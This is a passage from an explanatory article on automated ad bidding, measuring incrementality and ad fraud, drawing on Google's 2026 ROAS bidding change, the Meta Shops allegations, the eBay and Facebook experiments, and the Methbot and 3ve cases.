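Google also lets an advertiser with a ROAS target choose a tolerance, which allows the bidder to accept lower returns while it tries new search queries. A 10% tolerance turns a target of 2 into 1.8, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Target ROAS tolerance*. Google says the actual result should fall within about 15% of the adjusted figure, so even 1.53 would be in the expected range. The retailer with a 40% margin only breaks even at a target of 2.5. With a 10% tolerance and a result at the bottom of the expected range, it would lose about 23 cents on every dollar of ad spend. Unlike the August change, the tolerance applies only if the advertiser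 turns it on.

### What happened after August 17

The most detailed figures come from Smarter Ecommerce (smec), which manages Google Ads for retailers. Before the change, its median budget-limited campaign was beating its ROAS target by about 20%. That surplus was gone within three weeks, according to *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026). On a fixed budget, losing that surplus cuts credited revenue by about a sixth, which is serious for a retailer with thin margins but much less than the halving in Google's example.

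Two smec executives, Mike Ryan and Christian Scharmüller, presented the data on the company's podcast in October. They concluded that Google had identified a real problem and that the change did what Google had promised, but that it took effect much faster than the smooth transition Google had described.

These figures come from campaigns that one vendor, smec, has access to, and Google did not respond to them in the episode. The surplus is also a ratio of the actual return to the target, and Google had advised advertisers to raise their ROAS targets to match recent performance. Where they did so, the surplus would disappear without any loss of revenue. We therefore can't use the 20% figure to work out how much money advertisers lost.

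Click prices are some evidence that the bids changed. In September, Ryan published a chart showing that the median price per click rose for budget-limited campaigns and diverged from what other campaigns paid. At one British homeware retailer, the price per click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. Ryan's explanation, quoted in Schwartz (2026), *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update*, is that Google used to hold down bids in budget-limited campaigns to keep them within budget. When it stopped, he says, those campaigns began paying more, and "a sizable pool of cheap clicks" became available to everyone else.

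This fits the example. The campaign could spend $1,000 at an average CPA of $10 by bidding as if it had no budget limit, accepting costs up to $20 per conversion, but entering only a quarter of the auctions. It would then buy 50 conversions that cost less than $10 and 50 that cost more. It would leave competitors 150 of the 200 cheap conversions it used to get. Google has not published its method, and Vallaeys lists other possibilities, including changes in when and on which channels the budget is spent.

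Those cheap clicks also make the effect harder to estimate. Vallaeys suggests comparing the affected campaigns with similar ones that never run out of budget, but warns that the comparison is imperfect. If the second group picked up the cheap clicks, the same change may have lowered its prices. The gap between the groups would then overstate how much prices rose for budget-limited campaigns, and some advertisers would have gained from the change. Schwartz agrees with another commentator, Kirk Williams, that Google improved the system for everyone except the advertisers whose campaigns run out of budget.

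### Google's reasons and the critics' charge

Google says the old behavior was confusing and made results unpredictable when budgets changed. The table supports this, since a manager who sees 200 conversions for $1,000 might expect 800 for $4,000 but would get only 400. If the CPA is always $10, conversions rise in proportion to the budget until no more are available. Vallaeys considers this a benefit because such a target is easier to plan around and to explain to a finance team.

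In the example, however, all the added predictability comes from making small budgets less efficient. No budget in the table buys more conversions than before. That could be different in a real market, where an advertiser also benefits when its competitors give up cheap clicks.

Google gave advertisers about two months' notice. It disclosed the change on June 15, sent emails on July 2 and released a tool on July 6 that shows a campaign's recent results and lets the advertiser adopt them as the new target. The tool makes no recommendation for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions, so some of the smallest advertisers had to work out a target themselves. Google left all targets unchanged, so an advertiser that did nothing got the new behavior. Ryan complained on the podcast that Google had buried the news at the bottom of a blog post and made the change when much of the northern hemisphere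 was on vacation.

Critics see a conflict of interest. Toni Poulain, an executive at the ad agency Goodway Group, argues that advertisers should stop treating a platform's algorithm as an impartial employee. Google built the marketplace, the bidder and the system that measures the results, and it earns more when advertisers spend more. In *Google’s Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem*, Poulain says an advertiser's target turned out to be a price the advertiser had agreed to pay, though many had thought of it as a maximum that the platform would try to stay below.

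Google says the change will not directly increase what an advertiser spends and that its auctions work as before. This is compatible with Poulain's argument, since the campaign in the example pays Google $1,000 either way. But an advertiser that still needs 200 sales must now spend $2,000 if it leaves its target unchanged, and Google can sell the cheap clicks to someone else. Google's notice also encourages advertisers to increase their budgets.

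None of this shows why Google made the change. A company that only wanted its targets to mean the same thing at every budget could have made the same change. Poulain's agency also benefits when advertisers distrust platforms, because it sells the human expertise that Poulain recommends. Poulain concedes that an agency has a similar conflict if its income rises with its clients' spending.

The conflict is easy to miss in auction theory. Aggarwal and colleagues note that researchers often judge these auctions by "liquid welfare", a sum across all advertisers. Each advertiser adds either its budget or the most it would pay for its conversions at the target price, whichever is smaller.

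For the campaign in the example, liquid welfare was the smaller of $1,000 and 200 × $10, which is $1,000. After the change it is the smaller of $1,000 and 100 × $10, which is still $1,000, even though the advertiser has lost half its sales. Researchers use this measure because ordinary measures of welfare are hard to approximate when bidders have limited budgets. But when every advertiser is spending as much as its budget or target allows, liquid welfare equals the seller's revenue, so a high score isn't evidence that advertisers are getting a good deal.

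### When the seller also reports the results

What a platform chooses to count affects the advertiser's reports and the data that guides later bids. A dispute at Meta concerns one such choice.

In a complaint to a London employment tribunal, Samujjal Purkayastha, a former product manager on Meta's Shops ads team, alleged that Meta had overstated the ROAS of Shops ads by 17% to 19%. He had held the job from March 2022 until Meta dismissed him in February 2025. Shops ads led to product pages inside Facebook and Instagram, where people could buy without leaving the app. According to PPC Land, which drew on Adweek's account of the filing, the alleged cause was that Meta counted shipping fees and taxes as part of the sale for Shops ads, but left them out for its standard ads, as Google and other competitors did.

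Suppose the true figure for a Shops campaign was 2.12 and Meta reported 2.5, about 18% more. A retailer with a 40% margin would think it was breaking even while losing about 15 cents on each dollar it spent. An agent dividing a budget between Shops ads and standard ads would also have moved money toward Shops ads, even if both performed equally well. The complaint says Shops ads had no advantage without the added fees and taxes. According to Purkayastha, Meta's own data scientists found the discrepancy in early 2024, and the corrected figure meant that the Shops team had missed its main performance target.

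The complaint also alleges that Meta subsidized the bids for Shops ads by as much as 100%. A $2 bid could then compete as if it were $4, and the ad would appear more often than the advertiser's own bid would allow. The ads would look more successful for as long as the subsidy lasted, even if Meta had counted every sale correctly.

Andrew Hughes, the founder of the agency Louder, told the trade publication Mumbrella that Shops ads might have passed along the fees and taxes automatically from the retailer's e-commerce software. He added that it would still be Meta, not the advertiser, that decided to include them in ROAS. Meta said in a statement quoted in Mumbrella's *'A crack in the wall'* that allegations about the integrity of its advertising practices "are without merit" and that it was defending the case.

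Purkayastha's allegation that Meta inflated ROAS remains unproven. He asked for interim relief, which would have let him keep his job until a full hearing. The London Central Employment Tribunal dismissed that request on August 20, 2025, in *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others* (2025), but made no finding on whether Meta had inflated ROAS. As of January 2026, the government's case page, *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Ltd and Others* (2025), listed no other decision. The allegation also concerns a product that has since changed, because Meta was phasing out purchases inside its apps by August 2025.

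The platform's count can be wrong for other reasons, such as fake clicks from third parties, but here the alleged error came from Meta, the seller. An advertiser could have checked for this error by comparing Meta's figures with its own sales records. The alleged subsidy would have been much harder to detect, because advertisers do not see how a platform adjusts bids in an auction.

### Do advertisers do better when they follow the platform?

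A platform with a conflict of interest can still give good advice. Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos tested this in *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017), using data from Zillow, an American real estate website. Between 2014 and 2016, Zillow ran experiments in which local real estate agents bid in auctions for ad space instead of negotiating contracts. The real estate agents had small budgets and placed their own bids. Zillow gave them a tool that recommended the bid expected to buy the most ad views for their money.

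At first, agents used the recommended bid for less than half of their bid changes, but after more than five months they used it for nearly all of them. To find out whether agents had benefited from their early distrust, Jalaly and colleagues simulated the auctions in six of the most active markets and compared each agent's own bids with the recommended ones.

The comparison requires estimating what an ad view was worth to each agent, because nobody had recorded it. Jalaly and colleagues inferred this value from "regret", the difference between what an agent gained on average and what the best single bid would have gained in hindsight. For each agent, they chose the value that minimized regret, which gives the agent the benefit of the doubt by making its bids look as sensible as possible.

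Of the 72 agents in the comparison, about 21% did worse with their own bids than they would have done with the tool, 29% did better and 50% did equally well. The last group includes agents who followed the tool's recommendation. Agents could beat the tool partly because it ignored differences between weekdays and weekends.

Jalaly and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked trust in a tool that was working for them, and that Zillow should have given everyone the recommended bid by default. Their results don't fully support that conclusion. 21 agents beat the tool and 15 fell short of it, a difference that could easily be chance. The results do suggest that an agent could have followed the recommendations, saved the effort of experimenting, and probably done about as well. Google partly funded the research, which is relevant because the paper recommends that platforms set bids for their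 customers.

Zillow's tool also had a simpler task than a target-based bidder. Nearly all the agents ran out of budget at times, and the tool was meant to get them as much as possible for that budget. Google's bidder did much the same for budget-limited campaigns before August 17. The Zillow result is therefore better evidence for strategies like Maximize conversions than for a bidder that raises the average cost to a target.

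The agents could also test the tool by placing their own bids and comparing the results, and Jalaly and colleagues think this is how the agents came to trust it. An advertiser using Performance Max can't run the same test because it can't set its own bid in each auction.

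## How many of the reported sales did the ads cause?

A platform can count every sale correctly and still report far more sales than its ads caused. Ads tend to reach people who were already likely to buy, partly because advertisers ask for them and partly because the software selects them. When those people buy, the attribution rule credits an ad whether or not it caused the purchase, so the reported total can be too high even when nobody is trying to steal credit.

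### Ads for people who were about to buy

Most people who search for a shop's own name, as in the earlier two-campaign example, are already on their way to its website. The shop's ad often sits just above a free link to the same site, and many people click the ad because it comes first.

Retargeting shows ads to people who have already visited the advertiser's site. Someone who left a pair of shoes in an online cart yesterday is much more likely than a stranger to buy them, with or without an ad. Some of these people buy only because they saw the ad, but the sales report doesn't separate their purchases from those that would have happened anyway.

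*Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of how an automated bidder ends up favoring likely buyers. An advertiser will pay $100 per sale, and the bidder can show an ad to either of two people. Rival bidders offer $3.50 to show an ad to each person.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale with the ad | 4% | 2% |
| Chance of a sale without it | 3% | 0.1% |
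| Increase due to the ad | 1 point | 1.9 points |
| Usual bid | $4 | $2 |
| Cost per credited sale at $3.50 | $87.50 | $175 |
| Cost per incremental sale at $3.50 | $350 | $184 |

The usual bidder bids $100 times the chance of a sale, so it wins the auction for A and loses the one for B. The advertiser can then expect 0.041 sales from the two people together. Showing the ad to B instead would raise this to 0.05 for about the same money, but A looks twice as good as B when judged by cost per credited sale.

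An agent that divides a budget among campaigns can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Retargeting ads and ads on searches for the brand's name often have the lowest cost per credited sale, so the agent moves money toward them, and the next report seems to confirm the choice. Better predictions of who will buy don't help, because they also make the agent better at finding people who would have bought anyway.

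### What eBay found when it stopped advertising

In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), Blake, Nosko and Tadelis tested eBay's search ads by turning them off. In March 2012, eBay stopped buying ads on searches that included its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but kept buying them on Google for comparison. Clicks on eBay's free search results replaced about 99.5% of the lost ad clicks.

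The second experiment covered searches that did not mention eBay. eBay turned off its Google ads for these searches in regions with about 30% of its American traffic, and left them on elsewhere for comparison. After 60 days, Blake and colleagues estimated that the ads had lost 63 cents for every dollar spent, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 cents to $1.24. A conventional regression, which relates past sales to past ad spending, had implied a profit of about $16 per dollar.

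The ads did lead people who were new to eBay or rarely used it to buy more. But eBay spent most of the money on clicks from frequent customers, whose purchases the ads did not change.

eBay was already one of the best-known shopping sites in the world, so other companies can't assume the same result. If a small shop stops bidding on its own name, a rival may take the top place on the page, and some customers may never scroll down to the free link.

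### How a holdout works

A holdout works because the platform chooses it at random. The holdout and the group that can see the ads should contain about the same share of people who were going to buy anyway, so any difference in their purchase rates comes from the ads or from chance. The comparison uses total sales, not just the sales credited to the ads. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) notes that where a sale takes place therefore doesn't matter. If an online ad leads someone to buy in a store, the purchase still counts.

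Many people in the group eligible for ads never see one. They may not visit the platform during the campaign, or the ad may lose its auctions. Comparing only those who saw the ad with the whole holdout would bring back the original problem, since people who see more ads also spend more time online and tend to buy more there.

Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) introduced "ghost ads", which solve this by recording when someone in the holdout would have seen the ad. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes how Google and Meta apply the idea. Google compares people who saw the ad with people in the holdout who would have seen it, according to a simulated auction. People in the holdout see whatever ad would have won without the campaign.

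Meta enters the ad in auctions for everyone, including people in the holdout, but if the ad wins an auction for someone in the holdout, Meta shows the runner-up instead. Meta then compares average sales per person between the holdout and everyone else, counting only people for whom the ad entered at least one auction, whether or not it won. Dividing the difference by the share of the non-holdout group who saw the ad gives the average effect per person who saw it. The advertiser pays nothing extra, because Meta bears the small difference in price between the winner and the runner-up.

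Suppose the shoe shop's campaign targets one million people, and the platform withholds the ads from 10% of them, a typical share in Meta's experiments. In this holdout group, 1,000 of the 100,000 people (1%) buy shoes, compared with 9,450 of the other 900,000 (1.05%). Without the ads, those 900,000 people would have bought about 9,000 pairs, so the ads caused roughly 450 sales. If the platform credited the ads with 1,500 sales, only 30% of them were incremental.

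### Why an A/B test is not a holdout

Platforms also offer A/B tests, which compare two versions of a campaign but have no group that sees neither. Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*, warn that these tests suffer from "divergent delivery". The platform randomly decides which ad each person is eligible to see, but its software then shows each ad to the eligible people it predicts will respond.

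Suppose the shop tests an ad that offers 10% off its bestselling shoe against one for people who have never run before. The software may show the discount ad mostly to regular customers and the other ad mostly to people new to the shop. If the discount ad gets more sales, the shop can't tell whether the ad was better or its audience was more ready to buy.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common this is. They compared the groups in each test on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarize a person's interests and behavior for ad targeting. The difference between groups exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap, in 0.16% of comparisons across 3,204 holdout tests and in 22% of comparisons across 181,890 A/B tests.

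Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, argue that this isn't a flaw. An advertiser choosing between two campaigns wants to know how each will do with the audience Meta finds for it, and an A/B test measures that. This is a fair defense if the advertiser only wants to predict credited sales on Meta. But they also explain that A/B tests count only outcomes credited to the ads, and don't show which campaign has the larger incremental effect. An agent that picks its ads by A/B test could therefore favor the ad that finds more people like A. Advertisers can avoid this by giving each version its own holdout, which Meta's holdout tests allow.

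Advertisers can also make the two audiences more alike by using identical settings and choosing by hand where the ads appear. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests set up this way, but only three of the 181,890 met all of their conditions. A search over two years found another 17. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on how comments under a post affect readers, followed similar advice and also set the platform to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking engagement.

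### How many people a test needs

The shoe shop's estimate of 450 incremental sales is very uncertain, because chance could easily add or remove a few dozen buyers even in a holdout of 100,000 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −140 to 1,040, so the shop can't rule out that its ads caused no sales. Holding back half of the audience would make an effect of this size just detectable, but the shop would lose about 250 sales during the test instead of 50. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) gives this trade-off as a reason for not relying on experiments alone, since 50% holdouts would be very costly for advertisers and smaller ones are too noisy to judge individual ads.

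*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) shows that the problem gets worse when the advertiser asks about profit. The paper draws on 25 large experiments, mostly with American retailers. In its example, customers spend an average of $7 during the campaign, but most buy nothing and a few buy a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer has a 50% margin on sales.

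To earn a 25% return, the ads must raise sales by 35 cents per person, because 0.14 × 1.25 / 0.5 = 0.35. That would be a 5% increase, which most retailers would welcome. If σ is the standard deviation and δ the difference to be detected, each of two equal groups needs about:

*n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / δ)²*

The 2.8 comes from the common statistical standards of a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With σ = $75 and δ = $0.35, each group needs 720,000 people.

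That is only enough to show that the ads had some effect. The retailer needs 28 cents of extra sales per person to break even, so the test must detect a difference of 7 cents to tell a 25% profit from no profit. That is a fifth of 35 cents, so the test needs 25 times as many people, or 18 million in each group, and few advertisers have 36 million people to experiment on.

The experiments in *Close Enough?* had a median of over seven million people, yet a quarter of the measurements had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 10% lift. Lift is the number of extra conversions as a percentage of those that would have happened without the ads. For outcomes such as purchases, the median lift was only 5%. An agent that adjusts budgets every day can't measure lift this precisely every day, so it needs another signal between experiments.

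### Can statistics replace the experiment?

One cheaper approach is to compare people who saw the ads with people who didn't, and adjust for differences between them. But something else may explain both why a person saw the ad and why they bought the product.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), Bottou, Peters and colleagues give an example from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. People clicked the second ad on a page 7.5% of the time when the top ad had a high predicted click rate, and 6.2% of the time when it had a low one. A strong top ad seemed to help the ad below it, but when Bottou and colleagues split the pages by the second ad's own predicted click rate, the second ad got clicked less often below a strong top ad in both groups. The likely explanation is that people looking to buy something click more on every ad. Bottou and colleagues add that another, unmeasured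 factor could reverse the conclusion again.

Gordon and colleagues tested such adjustments on 663 large experiments that ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. They used the holdouts to measure the true effects, apart from random error. They then ignored the holdouts and tried to recover the same effects by comparing people who saw the ads with people who could have seen them but didn't. They had over 5,000 characteristics for each person, more than most advertisers can get, including Facebook's predictions of who would convert.

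The first method matched people who had a similar estimated probability of seeing the ad. The second, double machine learning, used one model to predict who would see the ad and another to predict who would convert, and combined them to reduce the bias.

| Type of outcome | Median lift in experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
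| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods greatly exaggerated the effect of the ads. The published version, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023), has slightly different medians for the experiments (28%, 19% and 6%) but reaches the same conclusion. An earlier study of 15 Facebook experiments, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023), found that such estimates were off by a factor of three in half the cases.

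*Close Enough?* found that the methods' errors were larger for retargeting than for campaigns aimed at new customers. This may be because visitors to a shop's website have intentions that even Facebook's data doesn't capture. The methods are therefore least accurate for the campaigns where an agent most needs a correction.

### When attribution comes close

Simple attribution can do better than these results suggest. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) compared Meta's last-click figures with 2,226 experimental results from the same period. On average, conversions within seven days of a click overstated incremental conversions by a factor of only 1.33, with factors of 1.2 for e-commerce companies, 1.5 for retailers and 2.0 for travel companies. Campaigns with more last-click conversions per dollar also tended to have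 more incremental ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Many of the ads clearly worked, too. In *Close Enough?*, 70% of the measured effects were statistically significant, and nearly all of those were positive.

Gordon and colleagues suggest that last-click attribution does fairly well on Facebook because people go there to browse. Someone who stops scrolling, clicks an ad and then buys may well have bought because of the ad. They warn against extending the result to search ads, where people have often decided to buy before they see an ad. The eBay experiments support that warning.

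Newer evidence from TikTok is much less favorable to attribution. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies the ads that TikTok buys to attract new users. It reports eight comparisons of attribution with experiments, across two channels and two markets. Attribution overstated the number of new users the ads brought in by 179% to 334%, so roughly 64% to 77% of the credited users would have joined anyway. Li and colleagues chose these cases as representative and kept the remaining figures confidential. Like eBay, TikTok is so well known that many people would find it without an ad, which may explain much of the difference from the Meta results.

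### Predicting the effect from past experiments

PIE uses past experiments to estimate the effect of campaigns that had no holdout. Each experiment is one training example for a model that predicts incremental conversions per dollar. The inputs include the campaign's settings and results such as last-click conversions. The model learns how well last-click conversions predict incremental conversions for each kind of campaign, so Gordon and colleagues don't have to assume that the last-click figure is right.

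For campaigns outside the training data, the predictions explained 88% of the variation in incremental conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for the raw last-click figure. Decisions improved less. A manager who kept only campaigns above some minimum return would make a different choice than with the experiment's results in 8% to 12% of cases using PIE, and in 12% to 20% using last-click attribution.

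PIE also needs a large and recent collection of experiments. When trained on only 50, it explained 37% of the variation, and predicting 2020 campaigns from 2019 experiments reduced accuracy considerably. It explained 72% for advertisers that were new to the model, but just 30% for small advertisers when it was trained only on larger ones, although the sample included few small advertisers. Amazon uses a version of PIE in its attribution system, and Meta has developed something similar. A single advertiser rarely has hundreds of experiments, so it would usually have to rely on a model owned by the company selling the ads.

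TikTok has run enough of its own experiments to correct its attribution figures. Li and colleagues trained a model on them to predict the true number of new users each channel brings in per day, using signals of how many people would have joined without ads. In later experiments, the model's average error was 91% smaller than that of uncorrected attribution. After TikTok's teams used the corrected figures to move money between channels, the share of credited users who would have joined anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. This change had no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed.

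*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* proposes a way to collect experiments continuously. Advertisers would randomly leave some people out of each list they send to an ad platform. Every campaign would then add to the training data for a model that works like PIE but makes predictions for individuals.

### Bidding on the effect of the ad

A bidder that knew the effect of each ad could avoid the mistake with persons A and B. Waisman, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Online Causal Inference for Advertising in Real-Time Bidding Auctions*, a paper first circulated in 2019, derive the best bid from auction theory. Let Y(1) be what the advertiser expects to earn from a person who sees the ad, and Y(0) what it expects from the same person without the ad. If the advertiser wins at price p, it gets Y(1) − p. If it loses, it still gets Y(0). Winning is better only when:

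*p < Y(1) − Y(0)*

In a second-price auction the advertiser should bid Y(1) − Y(0), the causal effect of the ad in money. The usual bid of Y(1) is correct only if nobody buys without seeing the ad. If a sale is worth $100, the right bids are $1 for A and $1.90 for B. The advertiser would lose both auctions at a price of $3.50, and it should, because either ad would cost more than it brings in.

The bidder has to learn these effects, but it can never observe the same person with and without the ad. Many learning methods for auctions favor high bids, because winning reveals what an ad is worth. Here the bidder also has to lose some auctions to find out what people do without the ad.

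Waisman and colleagues use a method called Thompson sampling. For each type of person and ad space, the software keeps a range of plausible values for the ad's effect, draws one at random and makes the bid that would be best if that value were true. Early bids vary widely, so they work like an experiment. As the software learns, the range narrows and the bids settle near the best one. In a first-price auction, the best bid also depends on what rivals are likely to offer, so learning the ad's effect overlaps less with learning what to bid. In simulations by Waisman and colleagues, the method cost the advertiser much less than a conventional experiment.

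Xu and colleagues had already tried bidding on estimated effects with real money, using Yahoo's ad-buying software. They randomly divided users into three equal groups. The usual bidder served one group, a bidder based on lift served another, and the third saw no ads from the test. Five advertisers took part for a week, with equal budgets for the two bidders. To keep the lift-based bidder competitive, Xu and colleagues scaled up its bids by the average ratio of total to incremental conversions. In the example with A and B, doubling the bids gives $2 and $3.80, which is enough to win B. This gets more sales from a fixed budget, but an incremental sale now costs about $184, which makes sense only if it is worth that much to the advertiser.

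The lift-based bidder produced more conversions. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), a monograph that summarizes the test, reports that the usual bidder was still credited with more conversions, because the attribution rule credited the last ad a person had seen. An advertiser comparing the two on credited sales would have chosen the usual bidder, even though it produced fewer conversions.

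In a live test, the bidder in *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2020) bid about a tenth as much as a conventional one, yet showed more ads and reached a larger share of people. *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) combines predictions of lift and clicks to make lift-based bidding practical for companies that buy ads for advertisers.

Those companies may still have little reason to adopt it. In Xu and colleagues' example, the company running the bidder pays for the ad space and earns $100 for each credited sale. Showing the ad costs $3.50 per person and brings in an expected $4 from A and $2 from B. The company therefore expects to make 50 cents on A, whom the ad barely influences, and lose $1.50 on B, whom it does influence. Xu and colleagues conclude that advertisers should pay for lift instead of credited sales.

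## What happens when an agent learns from fake clicks?

Some of the clicks and sign-ups in an agent's data do not come from anyone who could ever buy anything. The industry calls ad views or clicks invalid traffic when they do not come from a person with real interest. As PPC Land explains, the term covers networks of hijacked computers and rivals who click to drain a budget, but also search engines' crawlers and the second click of an accidental double-click. The Media Rating Council (MRC), which audits media measurement in the United States, says in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) that it avoids the word "fraud" because the word implies intent, which can't always be established.

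### Who earns money from fake attention

| Method | What happens | Who profits |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | Software loads pages, clicks ads and fills in forms | The website or ad network that sells the traffic |
| Click farms | Low-paid workers click ads or fill in forms all day | The farm's operator, and the website that hires it |
| Hidden or stacked ads | A real person visits, but the ads load in an invisible frame or underneath another ad | The website or app, once for each ad |
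| False site names | A seller offers space on a worthless page under a well-known publisher's name | The seller, at the publisher's prices |
| Made-for-advertising sites | People land on pages that exist only to carry ads | The site's owner |

Ad networks and exchanges between the advertiser and the website usually take a share as well. Wilbur and Zhu, in *Click Fraud*, a working paper later published in the journal *Marketing Science*, use the term inflationary click fraud for websites that click the ads they carry. In competitive click fraud, a rival clicks to use up an advertiser's budget. The rival earns nothing from the clicks, but once the budget is gone, it can move up the page without paying a higher price. (Click flooding, which steals credit for real customers, is a different scheme.)

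Methbot combined bots with false site names. Its operator, Aleksandr Zhukov, ran an ad network that other networks paid to place ads on websites. Zhukov instead rented more than 2,000 servers, programmed them to load the ads on blank pages, and claimed the pages belonged to over 6,000 publishers, including *The New York Times*. The bots faked mouse movements, stopped videos halfway, got past captchas (tests meant to tell people from software) and appeared to be signed in to Facebook. Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them falsely so the servers looked like home and office computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, the victims paid more than $7 million between September 2014 and December 2016, and Zhukov kept 75% of the proceeds.

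The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* describes the charges over another scheme, 3ve. Prosecutors alleged that between December 2015 and October 2018, the defendants loaded ads in hidden browsers on more than 1.7 million infected computers without the owners noticing. The defendants' servers also checked whether security companies had flagged a particular computer. Businesses paid more than $29 million for these ads.

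Both schemes are examples of adversarial Goodhart. If buyers treat mouse movements or a home internet address as signs of a real person, sellers have a reason to fake them.

### How fake leads take over a budget

Suppose a company that installs solar panels spends $1,000 a week on ads. It wants leads, which are people who fill in a form asking for a quote. Source A sells clicks from people at $1, and 4% of them fill in the form, so a lead costs $25. Source B sells clicks from bots at $0.25, and the bots fill in the form 5% of the time, so a lead appears to cost $5. An agent that minimizes the cost per lead tries B in the second week and records a lower cost than it did with A.

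| Week | Spent on A | Spent on B | Cost per click | Reported leads | Cost per lead | Real leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1.00 | 40 | $25.00 | 40 |
| 2 | $800 | $200 | $0.63 | 72 | $13.89 | 32 |
| 3 | $400 | $600 | $0.36 | 136 | $7.35 | 16 |
| 4 | $0 | $1,000 | $0.25 | 200 | $5.00 | 0 |

The reports improve every week, and an agent that minimizes the cost per click would make the same choices. If one real lead in ten becomes a customer, the company goes from four new customers a week to none. The company may not notice for a while, because people often take weeks to accept a quote.

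B's seller can also raise its price. With a target CPA of $25, a simple automated bidder bids $1 for a click from A (4% of $25) and $1.25 for a click from B (5% of $25). If B charges the full $1.25, $1,000 buys 800 bot clicks and 40 leads at $25 each. The company saw the same number of leads at the same cost in week 1, when all 40 were real, so a suspiciously low cost per lead is not a reliable warning sign.

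The damage may spread beyond B. If the bots mostly imitate people using one kind of phone late at night, an automated bidder may start paying more to show ads to anyone who fits that description.

A holdout experiment that measures leads doesn't catch this. These bots fill in the form only after clicking an ad, so their leads appear only in the group that can see the ads, and the experiment would count B's leads as incremental. A bidder built to pay for the effect of an ad, as the previous section described, would make the same mistake. Counting signed contracts for solar panels would reveal the problem, because bots don't sign them.

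### Sites that exist to carry ads

Made-for-advertising sites can pass every test for bots because their visitors may be real people. They typically have slideshow articles, autoplaying videos and a dozen ad spaces near the top of the page, according to KampaignLab's *Ad Fraud and Made-for-Advertising Sites* (2026), a marketing blog article. The ads appear on screen and the space is cheap, so these sites attract an agent that looks for the lowest price per view.

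In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, studied $123 million of spending by 21 marketers, which bought 35.5 billion ad views. About 15% of the money went to made-for-advertising sites. By the third quarter of 2025, the share had fallen to 0.39%, according to ANA (2025). KampaignLab attributes the drop to advertisers obtaining detailed records of where their ads ran, reading them and excluding the bad sites.

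ANA (2026) reported in May that the share rose again in the first quarter of 2026, to 1.1%, the latest figure available. The number of participating marketers grew from 54 to 86 in the same quarter, so newcomers may explain part of the rise. Participation was also voluntary, and advertisers that never look at such records may do much worse. Even among audited advertisers, the share in the worst quarter ranged from around 3% to more than 27%, according to KampaignLab.

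The ANA's audits also show that a low price can be misleading. In the second quarter of 2026, the advertisers with poorer results paid $6.55 per thousand ad views, while those with better results paid $7.90. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) also calculates the price using only the views that were measurable, visible on screen, free of fraud and outside made-for-advertising sites. By that measure, the first group paid $13.80 per thousand and the second $11.94. An agent told to minimize the price per ad view would buy the way the first group did.

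Quality scores can also steer an agent toward "AI slop", low-value pages that AI mass-produces to earn ad money. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body that fights ad fraud, measured slop with the ANA and the technology company Fiducia. TAG (2026) estimates that it takes 1.3% to 2.4% of spending on automated ad buying on the open web. Slop pages had a lower measured rate of invalid traffic than clean sites (0.05% against 0.32%), and more of their ads were visible on screen (77.2% against 74.9%), so an agent that filters on these measures would favor slop. Advertisers also paid more on slop pages than on clean sites for each thousand views that passed the quality tests.

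TAG found that 88% of the slop also counted as made-for-advertising. By that figure, slop on made-for-advertising sites alone would take between 1.1% and 2.1% of open-web spending, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's 1.1% for all made-for-advertising sites. The difference may arise because the benchmark also covers connected television, which would make its 1.1% a share of a larger total. The study found that mass-produced templates were a more useful signal than the quality scores. About 30% of slop sites used one, compared with 1.2% of clean sites.

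### Why estimates of fraud disagree

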